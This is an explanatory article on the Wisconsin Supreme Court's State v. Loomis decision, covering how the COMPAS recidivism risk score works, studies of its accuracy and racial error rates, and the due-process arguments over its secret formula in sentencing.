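# State v. Loomis and the rule that an algorithm may inform but not determine a court's decision

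## The case and the risk score behind it

*State v. Loomis* is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision on the use of computer-generated risk scores in criminal sentencing. A La Crosse County judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and Loomis objected that the judge had considered a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime. The company that sold the program kept the formula secret. The court upheld the sentence and allowed Wisconsin judges to keep considering such scores as long as a score is not "determinative", a term the court did not define.

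### The charges and the plea

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse on February 11, 2013. Two days later the State, which believed Loomis was the driver, charged him with five crimes: first-degree reckless endangerment, fleeing a traffic officer, operating a vehicle without its owner's consent, possessing a firearm as a felon, and possessing a short-barreled shotgun or rifle. Loomis denied any part in the shooting. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), wrote in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that an acquaintance, Michael Vang, went out with Loomis to buy food, left, and came back about fifteen minutes later to ask for a ride, during which the police tried to stop them. Rosenberg also wrote that DNA tests on the gun excluded Loomis and that the police found no gunpowder residue on him.

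No jury decided between the two accounts, because on May 24, 2013 Loomis entered pleas to the two lesser charges, fleeing and operating without consent. The prosecution dismissed the other three but had them "read in". In Wisconsin, this means that the judge may still consider them at sentencing, up to the maximum for the crimes of conviction, and that the State gives up the right to prosecute them later. The judge, Scott Horne, warned Loomis that the shooting charges would count as "a serious, aggravating factor", and later sentenced him on the basis that he had at least been in the car when the shots were fired. The shooting gave Horne a strong reason for prison that was independent of the risk score, and any estimate of how much the score mattered has to account for that.

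### What COMPAS takes in and what the judge saw

After the plea, Horne ordered a presentence investigation report (PSI), the background report that corrections staff prepare for a sentencing judge. The PSI arrived in July with a COMPAS assessment attached.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. The program uses a person's criminal file and an interview. According to *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), the State's answer to Rosenberg, the full assessment has 137 items, which are used to produce a needs assessment and a risk assessment. The needs assessment covers matters such as employment, housing and substance abuse, and Loomis did not object to it. The risk assessment is a chart of three bars, each running from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general recidivism (committing any new crime) and violent recidivism. The risk scores are based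 largely on criminal history. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve earlier arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He scored high on all three bars.

The number on a bar ranks a person against a "norm group", a reference population of offenders. Northpointe sorts the group's raw scores and divides them into ten equal parts, or deciles. In an example from the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a person who scores 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the group and riskier than 30 percent. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank, an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime. Finding out how often people with an 8 reoffend requires a study that follows them after release. Northpointe drew its updated norms from more than 30,000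 assessments done across the United States in 2004 and 2005. Each agency picks the norm group it thinks is closest to its own population, so the same raw score can produce a different bar in a different place.

Northpointe compares its risk scores to car insurance. An insurer knows how often drivers with certain characteristics have accidents and sets the premium accordingly, without knowing whether a particular driver will crash. Loomis's presentence investigation report likewise described the scores as the general likelihood that people with a similar history would commit a new crime.

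Northpointe's manual also describes the crudest way to read the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good," which it calls simplistic but a fair place to start. The prosecutor at Loomis's sentencing read the chart in much the same way, telling Horne that the report showed a high risk of violence, of recidivism and of pretrial trouble, and that all of these were factors in the sentence. The pretrial bar concerns misconduct on release before trial, which no longer applied to Loomis because he was already awaiting his sentence.

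Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections agencies decide where to place people, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. The PSI given to the judge recommended using the scores to identify people who would benefit from intervention and to set conditions of supervision. It cautioned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. Undated training slides from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, titled *COMPAS*, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

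COMPAS did originate as a corrections tool, but by the time Loomis's case reached the higher courts, Northpointe was selling it for sentencing too. *Connecting the Dots* (Brennan and Ilarraza, 2015), a white paper by two Northpointe researchers promoting risk assessment to courts, listed length of sentence first among the decisions the tools should inform. It recommended more incarceration for high-risk offenders and community alternatives or shorter terms for low-risk ones. The paper came out a year and a half after Loomis was sentenced.

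### Why courts wanted such tools

Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk assessments. Courts took them up as part of a movement called evidence-based sentencing, which aims to choose sentences partly by research into what reduces reoffending. The majority opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), opened with a landmark of that movement, a 2007 resolution in which the Conference of Chief Justices, a national body of state chief justices, backed sentencing and corrections policies based on the best research evidence about recidivism. The American Bar Association was concerned that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. A court that cannot tell the groups apart may therefore do harm by locking up the wrong people.

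On that argument, a risk score mainly serves to keep people out of prison. Brennan and Ilarraza made the same case for their product, citing an American penal population of about 2.2 million adults. But a tool that identifies low-risk people necessarily identifies high-risk ones too, and it rated Loomis high-risk.

Wisconsin had its own reasons for using risk assessments. In *State v. Gallion* (2004), its Supreme Court had told judges to distrust conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment" and to seek fuller information before sentencing, including information on a defendant's "propensity for causing harm". Bradley saw COMPAS as one way to provide that information. Decisions about treatment and the length of supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or a corrections officer's habit. Counties had used various instruments until 2012, when the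 Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for its staff statewide.

Bradley also cited a sceptic, the law professor Cecelia Klingele. Klingele had written that supporters of evidence-based methods were slow to admit how little reliable evidence they had, and that officials who did not know the tools' limits would probably misuse them. In much of the *Loomis* opinion, Bradley tries to act on both the advice in *Gallion* and Klingele's warnings.

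### The sentence

Horne sentenced Loomis on August 12, 2013. According to Schimel and Remington, most of the judge's remarks dealt with ordinary sentencing factors. Horne cited Loomis's chaotic childhood and his failure to make an honest effort to get past it, his "fairly continuous history of serious criminal offenses", his patchy employment and his treatment needs. The judge also said that the shooting might have killed someone and that Loomis had not taken full responsibility for his role.

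Horne then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The later dispute was about this explanation, which includes COMPAS among the reasons but does not show how much it affected the decision.

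Horne sentenced Loomis to four years for fleeing the officer, with two years in confinement and two on extended supervision, the supervised period in the community that follows prison in Wisconsin. He added a consecutive seven years for operating the car without consent, with four in confinement and three on extended supervision. The total was six years' confinement and five years' extended supervision, against a maximum of seventeen years and six months for the two crimes.

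Accounts of the case often get Loomis's sentence wrong. Cane, in *State v. Loomis*, a case brief on the website Quimbee, says Loomis received the maximum. Schimel and Remington gave a total of sixteen and a half years, which seems to include a separate case that Horne dealt with at the same hearing. The news organization ProPublica reported a further two and a half years for a parole violation. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the decision, also titled *State v. Loomis*, gives the correct figures of six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

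In the separate case, which concerned prescription pills, Horne had counted it against Loomis that someone died after he supplied them. Both sides later agreed that there was no link between the death and what Loomis had done, and Horne amended the sentence in that case. Loomis's complaint about COMPAS was harder to prove than this factual error, because he could check the answers that went into the program but not how it turned them into a score.

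### Dr. Thompson's testimony

In June 2014 Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that Horne had mishandled the read-in charges and that his use of COMPAS had violated Loomis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Horne rejected the first argument in July, finding the State's version of the shooting more consistent with the facts. The due process argument had its own hearing on January 6, 2015. The defense called Dr. David Thompson, a board-certified forensic psychologist trained in COMPAS and statistics, as the only expert witness, and the State called no witnesses.

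Thompson's main objection was to using COMPAS for sentencing rather than corrections. He thought a corrections department could use it to sort people into risk categories, estimate its budget and steer individuals into programs, but a judge deciding on prison has one person to consider. He argued that if 95 percent of defendants who go to trial were found guilty, it would still be absurd to tell the next defendant that he has a 95 percent chance of conviction and skip the trial. This comparison is a good argument against replacing a hearing with a group rate, but a weaker one against letting a judge look at the rate, since any forecast about a person, including a judge's hunch, draws on experience of other people.

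Thompson also worried about how judges would react to the chart. He testified that COMPAS itself might not overstate anyone's risk, but that a court using it might. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes at length his testimony that it is "very easy to be swayed" by the bars at the top of the report and so to lose sight of what is particular to the defendant. This was an expert's opinion about how judges think, and he offered no experiment to support it. More concretely, he said that a judge looking at the bars did not know how COMPAS compared the defendant with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

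Thompson testified that only age at first offense, current age and criminal history determined the recidivism bars. Schimel and Remington replied, citing Northpointe's manual, that the general scale also covers criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency, and that the violence scale includes problems with work and education. They were probably right, though the manual doesn't give the weights of these factors. Thompson also conceded that courts could use COMPAS to identify treatment needs, that everything it measured was relevant to sentencing, and that statistical tools combined with professional judgment produce the best decisions. This left the claim that judges should not use these particular bars to decide whether to send someone to prison, which was narrower than the claim Loomis needed.

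Horne denied the motion, adding that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

### Certification and the 2016 decision

Loomis appealed, and on September 17, 2015 the Court of Appeals certified the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, meaning it sent the case up without deciding it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015) reproduces the court's question, which was whether due process prohibits judges from relying on COMPAS, either because the program's secrecy keeps defendants from challenging its scientific validity or because it takes gender into account. The Court of Appeals was also constrained by *State v. Samsa*, in which it had approved a sentencing court's use of COMPAS earlier that year. The defendant in *Samsa* had raised neither argument, and only the Supreme Court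 could overrule that decision.

The State had argued in Horne's court that the judge did not rely on COMPAS. In the Supreme Court, its lawyers, Schimel and Remington, agreed that he did and defended the reliance as proper. The justices heard argument on April 5, 2016, and affirmed on July 13 without dissent. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack and Justice Shirley Abrahamson each wrote a concurrence.

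Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's majority opinion holds that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing without violating due process, provided the judge observes certain limits and cautions. The judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may help the judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be "the determinative factor" in that assessment. The judge must also explain the factors other than the score that independently support the sentence. Any PSI with a COMPAS assessment must include written warnings that state the limits on using the score and five cautions about the tool. Bradley concluded that the score had not been determinative because Horne had given enough other reasons for the sentence, and the court upheld Loomis's sentence.

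## How accurate COMPAS scores are and where their errors fall

Bradley's opinion allows a judge to weigh a COMPAS score alongside other factors, which is only worth doing if the score helps predict whether the person will reoffend. Most studies find that it does. COMPAS ranks people by risk clearly better than chance, but it still misclassifies many of them. The cutoff between low and high risk affects how many people it wrongly rates as high risk and how many it wrongly rates as low risk.

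### How researchers test a risk tool

Researchers test a tool like COMPAS by checking whether the people it scored went on to reoffend. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that were right. COMPAS gives a number rather than a yes or no, so researchers must choose a cut-off and treat everyone at or above it as predicted to reoffend. A false positive is someone who scored at or above the cut-off but did not reoffend, and a false negative is someone who scored below it but did reoffend.

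A high accuracy rate can be misleading when the crime is rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Police arrested 11 percent of them for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS was correct for 89 percent of the defendants, but predicting that none of them would be arrested for a violent crime would have been about as accurate.

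Most studies therefore report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a tool ranks people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.7 means that the tool ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly, not that 70 percent of people with high scores will reoffend.

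Calibration compares predicted rates of reoffending with actual ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people it rates at a 10 percent risk go on to reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, notes that very few validation studies report calibration. This is a serious gap for a sentencing judge, because a COMPAS bar shows only how a defendant's risk ranks against other people's.

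### The studies the court had before it

The most critical study that Loomis cited was a 2007 review of COMPAS by Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden for California's corrections department. As Bradley recounts, they found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person alike, that COMPAS measured the needs it claimed to measure, or that it predicted reoffending among California's inmates. They did not show that the tool had failed, but they could not recommend using it for individuals.

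Three years later the department published a validation study by David Farabee and colleagues that supplied some of the missing information. They described COMPAS as reliable though imperfect. The general recidivism scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, but the violence scale did not. This weakens the case for relying on the violence score, one of the three scores that the prosecutor cited against Loomis.

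New York's results were better. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services tested the recidivism scale in 2012 on people on probation outside New York City. The division's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* gives an AUC of 0.71 and calls the scale effective.

The State also conceded that no method is free of error. It cited a primer from the National Center for State Courts that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50, which is no better than a coin toss, and 0.73. In the same footnote, Bradley added that other studies gave COMPAS "higher scores" of 0.70 for internal consistency and 0.70 to 1.0 for re-test reliability. Those figures measure consistency. A tool has high re-test reliability when it gives the same person the same score twice, which it can do while predicting badly.

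COMPAS's accuracy looks fairly ordinary beside that of its competitors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report one review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A second review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75. The wide spread suggests that small studies are unreliable, and that a good result in one place is weak evidence that a tool will be accurate in another.

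Researchers cannot observe crime directly, so these studies usually count new arrests or convictions. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. A person who lives in a heavily patrolled area is therefore more likely to be recorded as a reoffender than someone who behaves the same way in a less patrolled one.

Bradley wrote that the court could not judge the reliability of the research and did not endorse any of it. Wisconsin had no validation study of its own, so the court approved the use of COMPAS based on tests done on other states' offenders.

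### ProPublica, Northpointe and race

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* appeared on May 23, 2016, seven weeks before the decision. Its reporters had obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County and checked who was later charged with new crimes. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a score that marked them as future criminals.

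The opposite mistake, failing to flag defendants who reoffended, favored white defendants. According to *Recidivism and the Failure of AUC*, an article on statistics.com, COMPAS missed 47.7 percent of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 28.0 percent of the Black defendants who did.

Northpointe disputed the analysis. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and that Black and white defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher-risk reoffended at similar rates. A separate team, Flores and colleagues, also defended the tool, finding an overall AUC of 0.71 and about the same value for each race.

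Equal AUCs for Black and white defendants do not rule out racial bias, because each AUC compares reoffenders only with non-reoffenders of the same race. If a tool raised every Black defendant's score by two points, both AUCs would stay the same, but many more Black defendants who would not reoffend would score above the cut-off.

Northpointe's own argument is harder to dismiss, because its claim and ProPublica's can both be true. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many of them the tool had flagged. Northpointe started with the people whom the tool had flagged and asked how many of them reoffended. One equation links the two:

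FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. This is the rate that ProPublica found to be unequal.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the whole group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. This is the rate that Northpointe defended as equal.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.

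The equation follows from counting people. In this example, a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 60 percent of them, or 300. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 40 percent, because the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

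In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 of the 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. Those 120 are about 17 percent of the 700 non-reoffenders, which is the false positive rate. In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend and the tool misses 40 percent of reoffenders, yet a non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

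In the Broward data, Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending than white defendants. When these rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have the same predictive value for both groups and also the same false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then "high risk" would mean different things for the two groups.

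ProPublica's figures do not prove that Northpointe wrote a formula that singles out Black people. Risk tools generally leave race out of their inputs, but they do use age, and younger people get higher scores. In Broward, the Black defendants were younger, averaging 29.5 years old against 35.2 for white defendants.

The equation does not show that COMPAS is fair, either. A Black defendant who would not reoffend is still about twice as likely as a white one to be mislabeled, and the label's equal average reliability for both groups does not help that defendant. The base rate also counts only recorded crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the equal reliability that Northpointe cited was calculated from the same skewed records.

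Later research has mostly used a standard closer to Northpointe's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of eleven studies of pretrial tools. The review found that predictive validity was broadly similar across racial groups, although three of the studies found it lower for defendants of color. They add that comparing error rates, which fewer studies do, might have given a different result.

### What a cut-off decides

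The dispute over race is about differences between groups at a fixed cut-off. Three researchers later used the Broward data to study how moving the cut-off affects defendants as a whole. Their test set contained 1,440 people, of whom 514 reoffended within two years. They imagined a judge who detained everyone at or above a certain score and released the rest. The last row and the totals in the table are calculated from their figures.

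| Rule | Wrongly detained (false positives) | Wrongly released (false negatives) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain at 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Detain at 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 |
| Detain no one | 0 | 514 | 514 |

Of the 478 people who scored 7 or higher, half reoffended and half did not, so detaining everyone in that group produces the same number of errors as releasing everyone. Accuracy is highest at a cut-off of 9, one step below the top of the scale.

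Most of the 577 false positives at a cut-off of 4 come from the cut-off itself rather than from poor prediction. In this sample, 1,018 people scored 4 or more, but only 514 people reoffended at all. Even if COMPAS had ranked everyone perfectly, the judge would have detained at least 504 people who were not going to reoffend. This is hard to avoid with a decile scale, which gives 70 percent of the norm group a score of 4 or more regardless of how many of them commit new crimes.

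A judge can't choose a cut-off from accuracy alone, because accuracy counts the two kinds of error equally, and many people would consider one worse than the other. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 detains another 202 people who would reoffend and another 338 who would not. Someone who thinks that trade worthwhile must believe that releasing a reoffender is at least 1.7 times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. That view may be defensible, but it is a moral judgment that data on reoffending can't confirm.

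The researchers object that judges using COMPAS make this trade-off without seeing it. The chart shows a score and a category, but not how many harmless people share that score. No legislature decided what trade-off is acceptable either, and the researchers think that a legislature, or a court with the constitutional power to do so, should.

The researchers probably overstate their case when they call the pattern a bias built into the software. Northpointe's manual leaves the cut-off to the user, and a judge, not the score, decides who is detained. A cautious judge without the software would also lock up many people who posed no danger. But Northpointe divides the scale into low, medium and high, and a judge with no other guide will tend to treat those divisions as the natural cut-offs.

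The researchers also trained a model to correct COMPAS for accuracy. It released 82 percent of the people who did not reoffend and about 61 percent of those who did. They offer it as proof that the balance of errors can be changed, but do not claim that theirs is the right one.

The test has limits when applied to *Loomis* because it concerns jail before trial and the data record new crimes within two years of the COMPAS screening. A sentencing judge chooses a punishment, which often lasts much longer than two years, and considers more than risk. Horne could have thought that Loomis deserved prison for his part in the shooting even if Loomis was certain never to offend again. A prison sentence would therefore not necessarily be a mistake for someone counted in Broward as a "false positive", meaning a person wrongly forecast to reoffend.

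### Comparisons with ordinary people

In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, which gave sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offenses. Their predictions of who would reoffend within two years were 62 percent accurate on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The result seemed to undercut one argument for COMPAS, that even an imperfect tool may improve on the intuition judges would otherwise rely on.

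Lin and colleagues, including Jennifer Skeem, who had criticized COMPAS in 2007, repeated the experiment with 645 participants. Under similar conditions they got nearly the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then changed the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, feedback that judges almost never get. In the original sample, 48 percent of the defendants had also reoffended, so it was sensible to guess "yes" about half the time.

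People kept overpredicting violent crime, even though the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare violent rearrest was. The base rate was 11 percent. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for people who received feedback and only 60 percent for those who did not.

Algorithms also made better use of extra information. In one sample, participants without feedback read fuller descriptions, covering topics such as work and drinking. The half of the sample they considered riskiest contained 58 percent of the people who reoffended, hardly more than a random half would. The riskiest half according to another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, contained 74 percent.

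Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think lay people probably did well in the 2018 experiment because they received feedback. Feedback can only be part of the explanation, because participants in the replication still reached 62 percent on the original task without it. The base rate seems to have mattered more. Neither experiment tested judges, and both gave participants only relevant facts, neatly presented. A judge also has the victim's statement, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner in court, which might help or distract. The later experiment supports the modest claim that a statistical tool often predicts better than an unaided person, especially when the outcome is rare.

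### Wisconsin since the decision

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) lists 29,181 assessments by department staff in the year to June 2025 and about $1.16 million spent on the Northpointe software. Staff use the results throughout a person's time in prison and under supervision.

Wisconsin had replaced the national norm groups before its Supreme Court ruled. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice to staff, announced that from January 25, 2016 COMPAS would compare adults with other people in Wisconsin. The old norms came from six states, none of them Wisconsin. The new norm group for the main assessment contained 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, with men and women ranked separately. The change did not apply to earlier assessments, including Loomis's from 2013,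 but for new defendants the court's caution about comparison with a national sample was already out of date.

Local norms increase the tool's validity, as the notice states, but only in a limited sense. Norming changes the group COMPAS compares a defendant to. Ranking a defendant against people in Wisconsin is more useful to a Wisconsin judge than ranking him against people in New York or Wyoming, but only a validation study can show how often people with a given score reoffend.

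No completed study of that kind appears to be public, but other users of COMPAS have checked it locally. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* retests the tool at a New Mexico jail that had validated it in 2020, because the jail's population and procedures had since changed. The study tests predictions of misconduct in custody, so its results have little bearing on sentencing, but it shows that repeated local checks are practical.

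The closest evidence for Wisconsin comes from a bachelor's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024). Loudermilk Bhatia obtained the corrections department's records of people who entered the state's adult prisons in 2019 and checked who had returned by June 2023. Each step up in COMPAS level, from low to medium or from medium to high, was associated with an increase of about eight percentage points in the chance of reincarceration, after controlling for age, race, sentence length and other factors. On average, then, the categories ranked people correctly by risk.

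This is encouraging but weak evidence. The thesis covers only people who went to prison, but a judge deciding on probation also needs to know about people who did not. More seriously, the department uses COMPAS levels to decide how closely to supervise people and how to respond when they break the rules, so a high-risk label may itself make a return to prison more likely.

The department has most of what a proper study would need. By early 2016 it and its county partners had completed more than 250,000 assessments, and it already tracks what people do after release. The study's results would depend heavily on how it defined reoffending. In the department's latest figures, 52.8 percent of the people released in the 2021 fiscal year were rearrested within three years, 36.7 percent were reconvicted and 33.1 percent went back to prison. A Wisconsin judge who reads that a defendant is at "high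 risk" of recidivism could reasonably take that to mean any of the three.

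## The due process claims and the secret formula

Loomis claimed that the COMPAS score had deprived him of three things that due process guarantees at sentencing in Wisconsin: accurate information, an individualized sentence, and a sentence that does not depend on gender. He did not ask the Wisconsin Supreme Court to decide how well COMPAS predicts crime. His lawyer, Rosenberg, told the justices that the case was "not about the reliability or validity of COMPAS". He warned that if a tool's apparent reliability could excuse a breach of constitutional rights, courts would soon be using unreliable tools too.

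### The right to see and answer the evidence

The claim about accurate information relied on two earlier cases. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had sentenced a man to death after reading a presentence report and withholding part of it from the lawyers. Florida argued that people would be less willing to talk to investigators if defendants could read what they said. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, but not a majority of the Court), found that the judge had denied due process by relying partly on information that the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain".

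In *State v. Skaff* (1989), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals extended this reasoning to ordinary prison sentences. The trial judge in a cocaine case had let the defense lawyer read the presentence report but not show it to his client. The appeals court held that the defendant had to be allowed to read it himself, because he was best placed to notice errors and omissions.

Rosenberg asked the justices to imagine a presentence report with findings of fact and a recommended sentence, but the defendant may read only the recommendation. That would plainly violate *Gardner* and *Skaff*, and he thought a COMPAS score was no different. Loomis could see three bars, but not how Northpointe had weighed the facts behind them.

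Bradley called the analogy "imperfect". In the earlier cases the judge had read something the defendant had not, but Horne and Loomis had the same COMPAS report. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

### Checking the answers without the weights

Whether this reply works depends on what a defendant can learn from the answers alone. Northpointe has published the general form of its violence formula, which Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law student's critique of the decision, quotes from the company's manual. With a separate symbol for each weight, it is:

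Violence score = (w₁ × age) + (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight, a number that determines how much an item counts. Northpointe sets each weight according to how strongly the item was related, in its own study data, to later offenses against people. The weights on the two ages must be negative, since younger people score higher. Northpointe does not disclose any of the five weights.

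Loomis could therefore have objected if the report listed twelve arrests and he had only eight. He could have explained an arrest, brought evidence about work or treatment that the program left out, or called an expert on the tool's general record, as he did with Thompson. He could not show that Northpointe gave arrests too much weight, that it counted the same conduct under two headings, or that the program had added up his items wrongly. He also could not tell whether correcting an answer would change his bar unless staff ran the program again with the new answer, and nothing in the opinion entitles a defendant to that.

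Questioning the person who prepared the report would not have helped much. Rosenberg quoted the corrections department's manual, which reminds staff that their training did not cover how the program weighs questions. It tells them to consult a supervisor if a court wants a witness who can explain the weights or the science. In earlier Wisconsin cases on committing sex offenders, by contrast, the State had presented experts who used actuarial tools, and the defense could cross-examine those experts. Rosenberg also cited a Texas court that had complained about another secret test, saying that for all it knew the formulas were sound mathematics or "the magic of young Harry Potter's mixing potions". Rosenberg accepted that COMPAS was presumably mathematics, but said a defendant still could not challenge its conclusions.

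The 21 answers may not have been the only information used in the scores. They covered criminal history, but Northpointe's manual also mentions criminal associates and substance abuse. Bradley hedged accordingly, writing that Loomis could verify the information "to the extent that" his scores came from his answers and public records. But Loomis never claimed that anyone had refused to show him any other information used.

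Freeman argues that the court misread *Skaff*, which depended on whether the defendant had the "means to ascertain whether there was any misinformation". The criticism is fair because Loomis had no good way to test whether the facts about him supported his score. Bradley did show that he could correct those facts if they were false, which is most of what *Gardner* and *Skaff* protect.

### The best defense of the ruling

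The federal government gave the most careful defense of the ruling, after Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in May 2017, Wall, Blanco and colleagues read *Gardner* more narrowly than Loomis or the Wisconsin courts had. They pointed out that the Supreme Court later treated Justice White's separate opinion as controlling, and White had relied on the special need for reliability in death sentences. On that reading, *Gardner* may not apply to prison sentences.

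Their main argument was that a doubtful statistical model is not the kind of false information at issue in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). In that case, the Supreme Court overturned a sentence because the judge had relied on untrue assumptions about the criminal record of a man who had no lawyer. They added that federal judges may receive a confidential sentencing recommendation from a probation officer, and that appeals courts uniformly allow this if the defendant has seen the facts behind it. This is nearly the reverse of Rosenberg's hypothetical, since the defendant sees the facts but not the recommendation. Loomis saw both the facts and the result, but not the method used to get from one to the other.

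This argument is strong, because no defendant can demand the exact weights a probation officer gives each factor, and the Constitution has never required a judge to supply such weights either. But a court can ask an officer to explain a recommendation, and one officer's poor judgment affects only that officer's cases, while a badly chosen weight in COMPAS would affect every defendant it scores. Wall and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that an undisclosed method could contain "a flawed actuarial approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter".

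Wall and colleagues were less convincing when they argued that Loomis's sentence did not depend even in part on the secret information. Horne had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the State had conceded that he relied on it. Wall and colleagues accepted the Wisconsin court's finding that Horne used the score only to reinforce conclusions he had already reached. They also limited their defense to that kind of use. They wrote that secrecy might violate due process if a defendant could not see the factual inputs, or if the score fed into a sentencing "matrix" or set a "presumptive" prison term.

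Another defense is that outsiders can test a program without seeing its formula. ProPublica and the researchers who followed it needed only the scores and records of later crimes. Freeman compares COMPAS to software that Volkswagen protected as proprietary and used to cheat on emissions tests. Yet researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the code. Outside tests can show how often COMPAS is wrong about a population, but a defendant cannot use them to find out whether it is wrong about him.

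### Whether the formula needs to be secret

Northpointe keeps its formula secret for commercial reasons. Freeman quotes the company calling the algorithm a "core piece" of its business, and competitors could presumably copy a published formula. The *Gardner* plurality put reliable sentencing ahead of Florida's public reason for secrecy, the need to obtain candid information, and a vendor's profits seem to deserve no more weight than that.

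Courts can also get risk scores without secrecy. Wall and colleagues noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed public tools that let defendants see exactly which items count and by how much. In her *Loomis* concurrence, Justice Abrahamson cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, a state would lose little accuracy by using a public formula.

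Freeman suggests that Wisconsin make disclosure a condition of its contract with Northpointe, then worth about $1.77 million, or at least let an independent auditor inspect the code. The *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis*, suggests excluding tools with secret methods. Few defendants could pay an expert to examine a formula, but one expert who found a mistake would help every defendant. Freeman admits that disclosure would not make a tool fair. Pennsylvania was developing its own tool in public, and critics still objected to the factors it used.

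### A group forecast and an individual sentence

Loomis's second claim was that the score led Horne to punish him for resembling other people. Wisconsin judges must fit each sentence to the particular defendant, a requirement *Gallion* called a "cornerstone" of the state's criminal law. Northpointe's 2015 manual gave this claim some support by acknowledging that the risk scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

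Thompson had explained the difference using Northpointe's own comparison to car insurance. An insurer that charges all teenage boys the same premium will overcharge the careful drivers and undercharge the reckless ones, but it can still cover its costs. A court can't balance its errors this way, because a correct forecast about one person does nothing to compensate another who spends extra years in prison because of a mistaken one.

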